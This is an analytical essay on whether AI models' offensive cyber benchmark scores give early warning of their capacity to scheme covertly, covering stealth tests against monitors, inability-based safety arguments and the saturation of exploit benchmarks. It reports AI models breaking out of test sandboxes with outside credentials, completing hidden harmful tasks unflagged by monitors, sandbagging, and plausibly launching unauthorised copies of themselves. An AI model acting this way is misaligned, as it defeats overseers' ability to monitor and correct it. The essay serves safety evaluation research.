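# Do offensive cyber scores give early warning of an AI model's ability to scheme?

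## What the two kinds of test measure, and why one might forecast the other

Offensive cyber evaluations measure how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI developers and government institutes run them on new models, mainly out of concern that criminals or hostile states could use a capable model. Some of the same organisations also run stealth or sabotage evaluations, in which a model has to carry out a hidden harmful task while another system watches it. These address the concern that the model itself could work against its operators without their noticing. There are many hacking tests but few stealth tests, so if hacking scores forecast stealth scores, evaluators would get early warning of a danger that few tests measure.

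### What scheming takes

Scheming is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it slightly more strictly. A scheming system must be misaligned (its objectives differ from those its developers intended), covert (it conceals its objectives and abilities) and strategic (it carries out multi-step plans rather than only reacting). Some earlier authors used the word only for a strategy that a model follows during its own training. Balesni and colleagues dropped that restriction because a model could also acquire an unintended aim during deployment.

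To scheme successfully, a model needs an unintended aim, an inclination to hide it, and the necessary skills. A model with an unintended aim but no inclination to hide it will show the aim, and its developers can try to correct it. A model that hides its aim badly gets caught. A model with the skills but no unintended aim will not scheme. *Scheming-relevant capability* is the set of skills a model would need to scheme successfully, whether or not it is inclined to. *Propensity* is how often a model does something without being instructed to.

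Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product:

> P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, given that it will)

A cyber score could be evidence of whether a model can scheme and of how much harm would follow, because a model that hacks well can do more damage once it tries. It is not direct evidence of whether the model will scheme. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents in use inside four large developers, similarly divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

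Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions, as recent models from the developer Anthropic show. In April 2026, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company described its Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It attributed the risk to the model's greater capability. By November, test results showed hacking skill rising while unprompted rule-breaking fell. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Mozilla found that it roughly doubled its predecessor's results in hunting for new bugs. Anthropic also placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox,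 most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, so the 3.1% may understate its tendency to break rules. The sandbox figures are a poor measure of scheming ability, because they would rank the newest model as the least able, which is almost certainly wrong.

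### What a hacking test measures

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and finding one is called vulnerability discovery. An exploit uses a known flaw to gain unauthorised control or access, and building one is called exploit development. Evaluators test these skills in several formats. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model attacks a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A program can mark the result, because in a well-made challenge the model gets the flag only if the attack works. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps on a simulated network, moving from machine to machine.

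Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the weaknesses of these formats. Solutions to public challenges may be in a model's training data. A test can reach saturation, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Developers also differ in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training they use to draw out a model's best performance, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

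Cyber ranges may contain no defenders, which matters more for predicting scheming than for assessing ordinary cyber risk. If nobody is trying to detect the model, it can score well without hiding its activity, so a high score is evidence that it can attack but not that it can stay hidden.

### What a stealth test measures

In a stealth test, evaluators give a model an ordinary job, such as a software task, and instruct it to also complete a harmful side task without raising suspicion. A monitor, a separate model or system, reads the tested model's actions and flags suspicious ones. It may also read the tested model's written reasoning, which many current models produce while working through a problem. The stealth rate is the share of attempts in which the model completes the side task and the monitor does not flag it.

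Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the report published with the models, gives typical figures. On one such test, with 24 pairs of tasks, Mythos 5.1's stealth rate was 16–17% when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when it could not. On another, set in realistic software environments, the rate was about 22% or 14%, depending on whether the model used extended reasoning.

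Because the evaluators instruct the model to do the hidden task, a stealth rate measures capability. It is no evidence that the model would do such a thing unasked. It also mixes two abilities:

> stealth rate = P(completes the hidden task) × P(the monitor does not flag it, given completion)

In its stealthiest configuration on the software test, Mythos 5.1 completed the hidden task in about half of its attempts. Its stealth rate was about 22%, so the monitor must have missed somewhat less than half of the completed tasks. A later model could raise this rate by completing more of the hidden tasks, without getting any better at concealment. A link between cyber scores and stealth rates might therefore be due entirely to ordinary technical competence.

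### The inability argument

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it could not succeed at covert action even if it tried. Balesni and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. *Scheming inability* is the argument that the model lacks the awareness and reasoning that scheming requires. *Harm inability* is the argument that a scheming model still could not cause an unacceptable outcome, even without safeguards.

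Anthropic's risk reports are the most developed example. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, starts from the premise that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Anthropic concedes that with enough computing time, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again, Mythos Preview might manage every task on the routes to harm that the company considered. The remaining argument that the model is unable to cause harm therefore concerns whether it can act covertly and succeed on the first try. Anthropic examined three abilities and found all of them limited: doing complex reasoning that does not appear in the written reasoning, keeping a secret, and judging when to act. Stealth rates were low in absolute terms.

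Much else depends on this finding, including Anthropic's argument that its earlier models probably had no coherent bad aim. Anthropic reasons that those models could not have hidden such an aim across heavy use, so signs of it would have surfaced, and none did. That inference is sound only as long as the models are poor at hiding. By the autumn of 2026, this premise was called Claim 1 and worded as "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities."

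The claim has become somewhat harder to defend. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's covert-capability tests, with a stealth rate 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on the software test, though no higher on the 24-task test. Anthropic judged that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker, partly because it had meanwhile moved to a stronger monitor. Two months later, Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities again. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic still did not think them high enough to invalidate its arguments, and for now basically agrees. Relying on a better monitor is reasonable, but the claim then depends on monitors keeping up with models, so it helps to know how much models' covert capabilities will grow in the next quarter. METR concluded that agents inside the companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started small unauthorised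 deployments of themselves but could not have made them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

Stealth tests measure covert ability directly, so the main reason to consider hacking scores as well is that stealth tests provide limited evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its covert-capability tests reproduces the tasks a real scheme would involve, and that it cannot rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model being tested. The tests also include few tasks. If each task counts as a single yes-or-no trial, a 17% rate over 24 tasks has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 24), or nearly 8 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 points for an 89.6% rate over 1,829 vulnerabilities. Repeated attempts at each task reduce the larger error somewhat, but they cannot make the 24 tasks representative of all the others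 that someone might have written.

Cyber tests also reach harder problems. thezvi calls one exploit benchmark essentially saturated by November 2026, but on another, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 challenges, some of which have no solution. Grading is also often mechanical. On the saturated benchmark, deterministic programs check whether the exploit had its intended effect, whereas a stealth rate depends on which monitor the evaluators chose and what suspicion threshold they set.

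Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, remains a problem for both kinds of test. Balesni and colleagues describe a threat scenario in which a model with very high cyber ability sandbags and receives a medium rating. If a model is already scheming well, its cyber score is no more reliable than its stealth score.

### Three meanings of "early indicator"

People who call cyber scores an early indicator of scheming ability could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

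The claim that cyber scores give early warning might mean that models that hack better also have higher stealth rates. Showing this would require a fair number of models that had taken both kinds of test, with the same monitor and comparable elicitation throughout. Successive versions of one model would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share training methods and most of their strengths. If the link held, a cyber score could help estimate a model's stealth rate when nobody had run a stealth test, but it would give no advance notice.

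"Early warning" might mean that cyber scores rise before stealth scores. This is the literal sense of "early", and testing it requires scores over time from several model families, on tests that stayed the same. It is also the easiest sense to get wrong, because a cyber test may measure progress from beginners' exercises onwards, while a stealth test stays at zero until a model is already very good. Cyber scores would then rise first even if a single, smoothly growing ability drove both. A convincing case would set the level of concern on each test beforehand and show that models cross the cyber level a roughly constant time before the stealth level. It would also show that adding past cyber scores improves a forecast of stealth scores based on past stealth scores alone.

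Or they might mean that a low cyber score rules out a high stealth rate, because some skill that hacking tests measure is necessary for covert action. Only this meaning would let a developer support an inability argument with a cyber result. It requires that no properly elicited model has both a low cyber score and a high stealth rate, which a correlation between the two measures can't establish. A single clear exception would refute the rule, while each model that fits it adds only a little support. If ten independent low-scoring models all had low stealth rates, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as 26%, since at that share there would be about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of finding no exceptions among ten models. If hacking skill is necessary but not sufficient, a *high* cyber score shows only that a lack of this skill no longer prevents covert action.

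### Four explanations to test

At least four explanations could explain any pattern in the scores. More than one can be true at once, so the practical question is how much each contributes.

Hacking and covert action may draw on the same adversarial skill, since both involve working against a system built to stop you. Both require picturing the defences, finding a gap and acting at the right moment, often with no second try. Anthropic makes a version of this claim about Mythos Preview, saying that its strength in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it more capable at working around restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum lists staying hidden among the skills that cyber range exercises can test. If this explanation is right, cyber scores should help predict stealth even among models of equal general ability.

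General capability alone may explain the link. Better models are better at nearly everything, and the planning, coding and attention to instructions that improve both hacking and hiding would also raise scores in chemistry or law. On this view, cyber scores do forecast stealth, but a broad index of capability, built on the general factor that accounts for most of the differences between models, would forecast it just as well. Of the four explanations, this is probably the baseline the others have to improve on.

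Hacking and stealth may be separate skills. A hacking test rewards a model for breaking into a system, and the model can usually think aloud freely as it works. Stealth requires a model to control what it writes and leave things out. There is some support for this view in Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. Although the model was a large step up in capability, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6 when told to keep a password secret over long conversations. Anthropic also expects it to be significantly less capable when working covertly than when working openly, on any task where step-by-step reasoning helps. If the skills are separate, a developer could train an excellent hacker that is bad at hiding, or a stealthy model whose low cyber scores would give no warning of its stealth.

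**Measurement error.** The scores may reflect the testers' choices as much as the models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a stealth rate of about 3.8% for Mythos Preview on the 24-task test, in transcripts with long written reasoning. In September, after a fresh search for effective prompts, the same model scored 16–17% against a stronger monitor that could read its reasoning, level with Mythos 5.1. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures cover slightly different runs. Measurement error can create a spurious correlation between cyber and stealth scores, for instance if developers put more effort into elicitation on both kinds of test with each release. It can also hide a real correlation. When the errors are random, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the cyber score × reliability of the stealth score), where reliability is the share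 of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. With invented but plausible reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.54.

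## Listing the skills that hacking and scheming share, and those they do not

Before correlating any scores, an evaluator should write down which cyber tasks they expect to correlate with stealth, and why. This largely avoids mistaking a chance correlation for a real link. If an evaluator compares stealth rates with ten independent cyber measures that have no real connection to stealth, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Real cyber measures overlap, so the actual chance would be lower.

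Balesni and colleagues describe capability evaluation as starting from a graph of the abilities that a threat requires, after which evaluators write tasks for each ability. If an ability has no test of its own, evaluators need to be confident that poor results on the existing tests predict poor results on the missing one. Balesni and colleagues warn that ability often does not carry over straightforwardly between related tasks. A developer who treats a low cyber score as evidence of low covert ability assumes that it does. Balesni and colleagues do not make that assumption, and they list cyber offence among the abilities a model would need to cause harm, separately from the reasoning it would need to scheme.

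### What an intruder does

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, sorts those skills into five main groups in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*: gathering intelligence about the target, building malicious software, using existing tools, staying hidden, and getting in. The last group covers finding flaws, writing exploits, spotting which systems have an already known flaw, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Irregular treats staying hidden, which it calls *operational security*, as a separate skill. It leaves out coding, planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity, though it acknowledges that weak planning commonly holds models back. This omission matters because long-range planning is among the abilities that hacking and scheming are most likely to share, and if planning explains the link between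 them, that link does not involve any skill specific to cybersecurity.

A person can be very good at breaking into computer systems and have little practice at going unnoticed. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals who break into systems with the owners' permission. When hunting for unknown flaws, these testers form a mental model of how the software should behave and probe for departures from it. An odd response might be a vulnerability, a filter working as intended or a harmless bug, and the tester has to decide which before choosing the next probe. How much the testers hid depended on the type of job. Red-teaming, in which a team pursues a specific mission against a company and also tests its defenders' response, was always covert and took three or four people 30 days or more. Hiding was optional in an ordinary penetration test, which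 took five to ten days, and testers of industrial control systems never hid.

Real attackers have to evade defences. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts techniques by purpose. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) tabulates a version in which evading defences has 457 entries, the most of the twelve purposes listed and nearly a quarter of the total. A CTF that scores only the flag gives no credit for using any of these techniques.

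### What a covert model would have to do

Balesni and colleagues describe scheming as starting with reasoning. The model has to recognise that someone with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it achieves its own. It then has to conclude that it should play along for now, get around the oversight, or change the overseer's goals, and be able to act on that conclusion. The steps after that all resemble an intrusion to some degree. The table compares scheming with intrusion, and its "overlap" column is based on judgement rather than measurement.

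| Step | In an intrusion | In covert misbehaviour by a deployed model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The test or the client supplies it, along with permission | The model must have an aim of its own and judge whether pursuing it is worth the risk | Little |
| Surveying the target | Mapping machines, software and accounts, usually by probing them | Inferring who or what is watching, mostly from indirect signs, since probing may itself look suspicious | Partial |
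| Forming a hypothesis about a flaw | Asking where software might depart from its designers' expectations | Asking what the overseers failed to anticipate | Large in reasoning, small in knowledge |
| Acting on it | Writing and running an exploit, with many attempts allowed | Completing a harmful task alongside an ordinary job | Large if the harmful task is technical |
| Chaining steps | Moving from one machine to the next over hours or days | Pursuing an aim over a long period, perhaps across sessions that share no memory | Partial |
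| Avoiding notice | Often optional; the watchers are mainly security software and its operators | Always necessary; the watchers may read the model's actions and its reasoning | Partial at best |
| Recovering from failure | Reading the error and trying again | Keeping the overseers' trust after a mistake that they may have seen | Little |
| Staying consistent | Seldom tested | Behaving the same way over many conversations, some of which are tests | Little |
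| Knowing oneself | Not needed | Knowing how its developers trained it, how they test it and what it tends to give away | None |

The shared skills are mostly in the middle of the table. A good hacker and a good schemer would both model an opponent, look for routes that a designer did not foresee, and keep a long plan coherent. It would also help both to know what gets recorded and who reads the records. Even these shared skills differ in content. A network's records are largely machine logs in known formats, whereas a monitor judges what an action means and may be able to read the model's written reasoning.

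Feedback is probably the largest difference. In a CTF, the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't, and a failed attempt uses only time and compute. A schemer that hears nothing cannot tell whether its overseers missed the action or are investigating it, so it has no safe way to practise. Because a program can mark hacking exercises automatically, a developer can train a model on many of them and raise its cyber scores quickly without giving it any practice at judging human suspicion.

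Social modelling also matters more in scheming than in hacking, because some of a schemer's overseers are people. An intruder who attacks only software can ignore what anyone believes, but a schemer has to keep track of what its overseers believe about it and what would surprise them.

Stealth tests fall between the two columns. Because the evaluators assign the hidden task, the model doesn't have to choose a goal, weigh the risk, or work out that it has overseers to deceive. In these respects a stealth test is closer to a CTF than to scheming. Cyber scores may therefore correlate more strongly with stealth rates than with the ability to scheme, which nobody can measure directly.

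Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Gemini recognised that a test environment was contrived and took undesired actions anyway, typically because it read the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. In its reasoning, the model often called the environment a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. Those tests measured behaviour rather than stealth, but a model with a lot of CTF practice might also treat a stealth test as a puzzle and score well because the format is familiar. Cyber and stealth scores would then correlate even without a shared adversarial skill.

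### The case for one adversarial skill

People in computer security have long believed in a way of thinking that outlasts any particular technology. The classic statement is Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, which opens with a toy ant farm whose maker posts live ants to buyers. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send them to any address a customer gave. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people can't help thinking about how to make them fail. He also thinks this habit is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking.

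If he is right, the scarce part of hacking skill carries over to other fields. Someone who has it can apply it to a shop, an election or a monitoring system after learning how that particular system works. Security work, red-teaming and alignment research would then all exercise the same ability, since each asks how a safeguard fails against an intelligent opponent. In alignment research, that opponent is the model. A model that learned to do any of these jobs well would have practised most of what scheming requires, and would lack only the motive.

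Švábenský and Cermak (2018), writing about security teaching in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, also call adversary thinking essential for security experts and note that CTF games are often used to practise it. The professionals Happe and Cito interviewed said that skills carried over from CTFs to paid work and from paid work to CTFs.

The most interesting human evidence comes from an experiment on lying in *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013). In small groups, 51 adults took turns stating true or false opinions while the others judged whether to believe them. Cash prizes went to the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. People whose lies were harder to tell from their truths were also better at catching other people's lies (a correlation of about 0.35). Neither ability correlated significantly with IQ. The experimenters told participants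 when to lie, much as evaluators instruct a model in a stealth test. The result fits the common-skill view because the same ability helps with both deceiving and detecting deception, and it depends little on general intelligence.

### The case for general reasoning plus domain knowledge

That experiment provides limited evidence. With 51 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.08 to 0.57. Only 31 of them took the IQ test, too few to rule out a correlation with IQ as high as 0.5. Wright and colleagues report that their group has since replicated the link between lying well and detecting lies, but no other laboratory had tested it when they wrote. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, a later paper from the same laboratory, notes that two earlier studies with non-interactive tasks found no such link.

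Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, tested a larger group of 134 people on a narrower kind of deception. Participants filled in questionnaires to look like ideal candidates for various jobs, or like patients with a particular disorder. People who were good at one kind of faking tended to be good at the other, and a single general factor best explained performance on both. That factor correlated strongly with the ability to read other people's emotions. After the researchers adjusted for general mental ability, measured with tests of working memory, only small correlations with such social and emotional abilities remained. General ability therefore seems to account for much of what faking shares with reading emotions, which is a closer skill to faking than hacking is.

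The security mindset may not be a single thing. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals and found three connected parts that develop in different ways: watching for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether the resulting flaws matter. All 21 identified strongly as having the mindset, so we can't tell from the interviews how it differs from being clever and knowing a lot about security. The transfer that Happe and Cito's interviewees reported was between two kinds of hacking, and it was limited, since specialists in fields such as industrial control systems found CTFs introductory and shallow.

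*What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (2026) adds theoretical support, arguing that if the target is digital, discrete and computable, hacking reduces to manipulating symbols. An attacker in effect programs the target through its inputs, which is the sort of work language models do in general. Hacking therefore plausibly needs no special faculty, although proving that a task reduces to symbol manipulation doesn't show which abilities a given model uses for it. The assumptions also fit scheming less well, because a schemer's targets include people.

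For models, the best evidence comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the refusal training from 22 openly available models and had them try to persuade other models to break their safety rules, in over 600 pairings of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84. This leaves limited room for an adversarial talent separate from general ability. However, the attackers ranged from very weak to moderately strong, and correlations are usually higher across such a wide range than among models of similar strength, where a separate talent would be easier to see.

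In the same study, attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam, including psychology and philosophy, than with the science and engineering parts. If manipulating another model depends more on social understanding than on technical knowledge, deceiving a monitor may as well. Hacking tests mostly measure technical knowledge, so they would then be a weaker predictor of stealth.

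On this evidence, general reasoning and domain knowledge probably explain most of the variation in both hacking and stealth. The two may also share a smaller component, mainly where a cyber task requires concealment or dealing with people.

### Predictions for each type of cyber task

A cyber skill could help a model complete a hidden task without helping it avoid being flagged by the monitor, or the reverse. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes asking which stage of an attack is the bottleneck, and that question is useful here too. On the software test, Mythos 5.1 completed about half of its hidden tasks and had a stealth rate of about 22%. The rate would have been about 44% if it had completed all of them and the monitor had missed the same share, and about 50% if it had still completed half and the monitor had missed everything, so failing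 tasks and being caught limited the rate almost equally.

The predictions below therefore treat the two parts separately. They are guesses about models of equal general capability facing the same monitor. If general capability varied, almost every entry would be "strong". The monitor is held constant because Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and something similar may hold between a model and its monitor.

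| Type of cyber task | Link to completing the hidden task | Link to escaping the flag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs and isolated skill exercises | Weak | Close to none | Short tasks with a given goal and quick proof of success |
| Vulnerability discovery | Weak to moderate | Weak | Rewards the search for unforeseen paths, but in code |
| Exploit development | Moderate | Close to none | Demanding engineering with free retries |
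| Cyber range without defenders | Moderate to strong | Weak | Long plans and recovery from errors, with nobody watching |
| Cyber range with active defenders | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Adds an opponent who may notice |
| Social engineering | Close to none | Moderate | Requires a model of what people believe and find suspicious |
| Operational security | Weak | Moderate to strong | Concealment is the task itself |

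Scores for discovery and exploitation are the most plentiful, but by this reckoning they are among the less informative measures of concealment. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is one attempt to build the more promising tasks, which are scarcer. Its fullest scenarios simulate a whole attack campaign, including monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and employees whose wariness varies with their role. Irregular says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to chain them together or fix their own errors, so models can rank differently on isolated exercises and on campaigns.

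Some developers use both kinds of test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws on 40 of Irregular's isolated challenges and 10 CyScenarioBench tasks, which in principle lets an evaluator check which set tracks stealth better. The CyScenarioBench set ought to be more informative, but its scores are noisier because it has fewer tasks. At a 50% success rate, and counting each task as one trial, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for ten tasks and about 8 for forty.

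An observation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre fits the prediction for undefended ranges. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the centre reported in March 2026 that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. It also found that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The models had evidently become much better at attacking without learning to do it quietly. But a model may not try to avoid detection unless it is asked to, so the noise is weak evidence that these models couldn't.

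The two accounts imply different results once an evaluator controls for general capability. If there is one adversarial skill, even CTF scores should still predict which models the monitor fails to flag. If there is only general reasoning plus domain knowledge, CTF and exploit development scores should no longer predict this, and any remaining link should be in the last three rows of the table. On the first account, a strong general model with little cyber training should also hide worse than its general ability suggests, while on the second it should hide about as well as other models of equal general ability.

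## Choosing cyber measures that still separate models

Testing these predictions requires cyber scores that differ between models. A saturated test cannot help forecast which model has the highest stealth rate, and a nearly saturated one helps little, because the remaining differences are often no larger than the noise. By late 2026, many of the best-known cyber tests were saturated or nearly so, including one that was only six months old.

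### Capture-the-flag suites

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level challenges from four hacking competitions. A model's score is the average share of challenges it solves in a single attempt, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The website AI World reports that the hardest challenges took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 17%, and Opus 4.6 reached about 100% with 30 tries at each challenge. In April 2026 Mythos Preview solved all of them on the first try, so no later model can score higher.

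The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, sorts its own CTF challenges into four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) and scores them by average success in a single attempt. Epoch AI treats each tier as a separate benchmark, which is sensible because the expert tier can still separate models that score near 100% on the easier ones. Averaging the tiers would shrink the gap between such models. If two models both scored 100% on three tiers and differed by 20 points on the fourth, their averages would differ by only 5 points.

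The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, retires as saturated OpenAI's older tests of this kind, an internal CTF set and CVE-Bench (a set of vulnerable web applications). The internal set was bound to saturate early because OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts.

A test may fail to separate two particular models even when both score well below 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 isolated challenges. Astra averaged 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research, while Sol averaged 94% and 85%. But on evasion, which is probably the part of the suite most relevant to stealth, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though Astra is a much stronger hacker.

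CTF scores remain useful for studying older models, which Cybench separates well. But most of those models were probably too weak to score above zero on a stealth test, in which case there is hardly any variation in stealth for their CTF scores to predict.

### Vulnerability discovery

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This is closer to reproducing a flaw than to discovering one. Scores are now close together. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The two OpenAI models were less than 4 points apart on CyberGym but nearly 14 points apart on ExploitGym, a harder test of exploit development.

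The highest achievable score on CyberGym is also below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and suspected that the maximum was lower than the resulting figure of about 95%. Anthropic has stopped reporting CyberGym results because the test is saturated.

In June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. There are now a few candidates, the largest of which is Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, the test of 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on it, and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. If each flaw counts as one trial, that gap is about seven times its standard error, so the test separates these models easily. Scores can rise by perhaps 10 more points. Some of these public flaws may have been in the models' training data.

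The results on SEC-bench Pro, which has 183 flaws in two browser engines, are less clear. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. OpenAI also found that the public grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, and added an AI agent to check.

Irregular's FrontierCyber leaves much more room for scores to rise. Its 226 challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model has to achieve a stated objective by any route it can find. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, and neither solved any of the seven in the top difficulty class. The difficulty labels are predictions, and they aren't very accurate. Irregular reports that Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but 30% of the "medium" ones. The total is therefore a better measure than the results by class.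 But most challenges require both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the total doesn't measure discovery alone.

### Exploit development and the value of partial credit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has the most informative design for testing exploit development. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. Each turn is one round of reasoning plus one action.

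Most exploit tests record only whether the attack worked. Lee and Brumley instead check for 16 separate capabilities, arranged in five tiers. In the first tier, the model only gets the faulty code to run. In the second, it triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash. In the third, it gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region that limits the damage from such flaws. In the fourth, it gains access to memory outside the sandbox, and in the fifth, it takes over the program and runs its own code.

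Programs check every capability, with no AI judge. For a crash, the grader runs the model's submission on the vulnerable and repaired versions and compares the results. For memory access, it places a random number in memory and checks whether the submission can retrieve it. It repeats the check with new random values, so a memorised answer fails.

The table gives results for five of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested. Each figure is the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached that level in at least one of three attempts.

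| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have produced only the last column, where eight of the nine models score zero. It would not have distinguished Opus 4.7 from Haiku 4.5, although one triggered nearly five times as many flaws as the other. A score of 0 out of 41 shows only that a model's success rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

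Test theory has a simple formula for this. In the most basic model of test scores, the chance *p* of passing an item depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The information that the item gives about ability is then:

> information = p × (1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail result is highest, at 0.25, when the test-taker has an even chance of passing, and falls to zero when success or failure is certain. For Opus 4.7, triggering the flaw gives about 0.24 per item and running its own code gives roughly zero. For Mythos Preview, triggering the flaw gives only 0.09 and running its own code gives 0.25. Scoring several tiers therefore provides a useful measure for both models, while a single threshold would suit only one. Reaching one tier is usually a precondition for the next, however, so 41 flaws with 16 checks each provide far less information than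 656 separate tasks.

The choice of rung can also determine whether cyber scores seem to rise early. Several models could routinely trigger flaws but could not run their own code. The score on that higher rung then jumped from zero to 18 with Mythos Preview. An evaluator might therefore find that cyber scores rise well before stealth rates on the lower rung, but no earlier on the top one.

Even this benchmark has almost no room left to separate stronger models. The best score rose from 69% for Mythos Preview to 78% for Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Astra reached 100% in September. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, thezvi described the benchmark as essentially saturated.

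Part of that saturation comes from the scoring rule. OpenAI gave Astra full credit for a flaw if the model ran its own code in any of five attempts. Anthropic reports results by run, and Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in five attempts on 98% of them (1 − 0.46^5). The flaws vary in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but best-of-five scoring still approaches its maximum long before single-attempt scoring does. Evaluators who want to keep using ExploitBench should report single-attempt results.

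Astra's score may also partly reflect memory. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI responded with a new set of 20 V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On these, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze. The new set again leaves room for higher scores, but it is a much smaller sample, and the flaws will be new only to models whose training data ends before that summer.

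*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is now the best large test of exploit development. It has 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, though developers now use a version with 869. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a hidden flag. An AI judge then checks that the attack used the intended flaw, and there is no partial credit.

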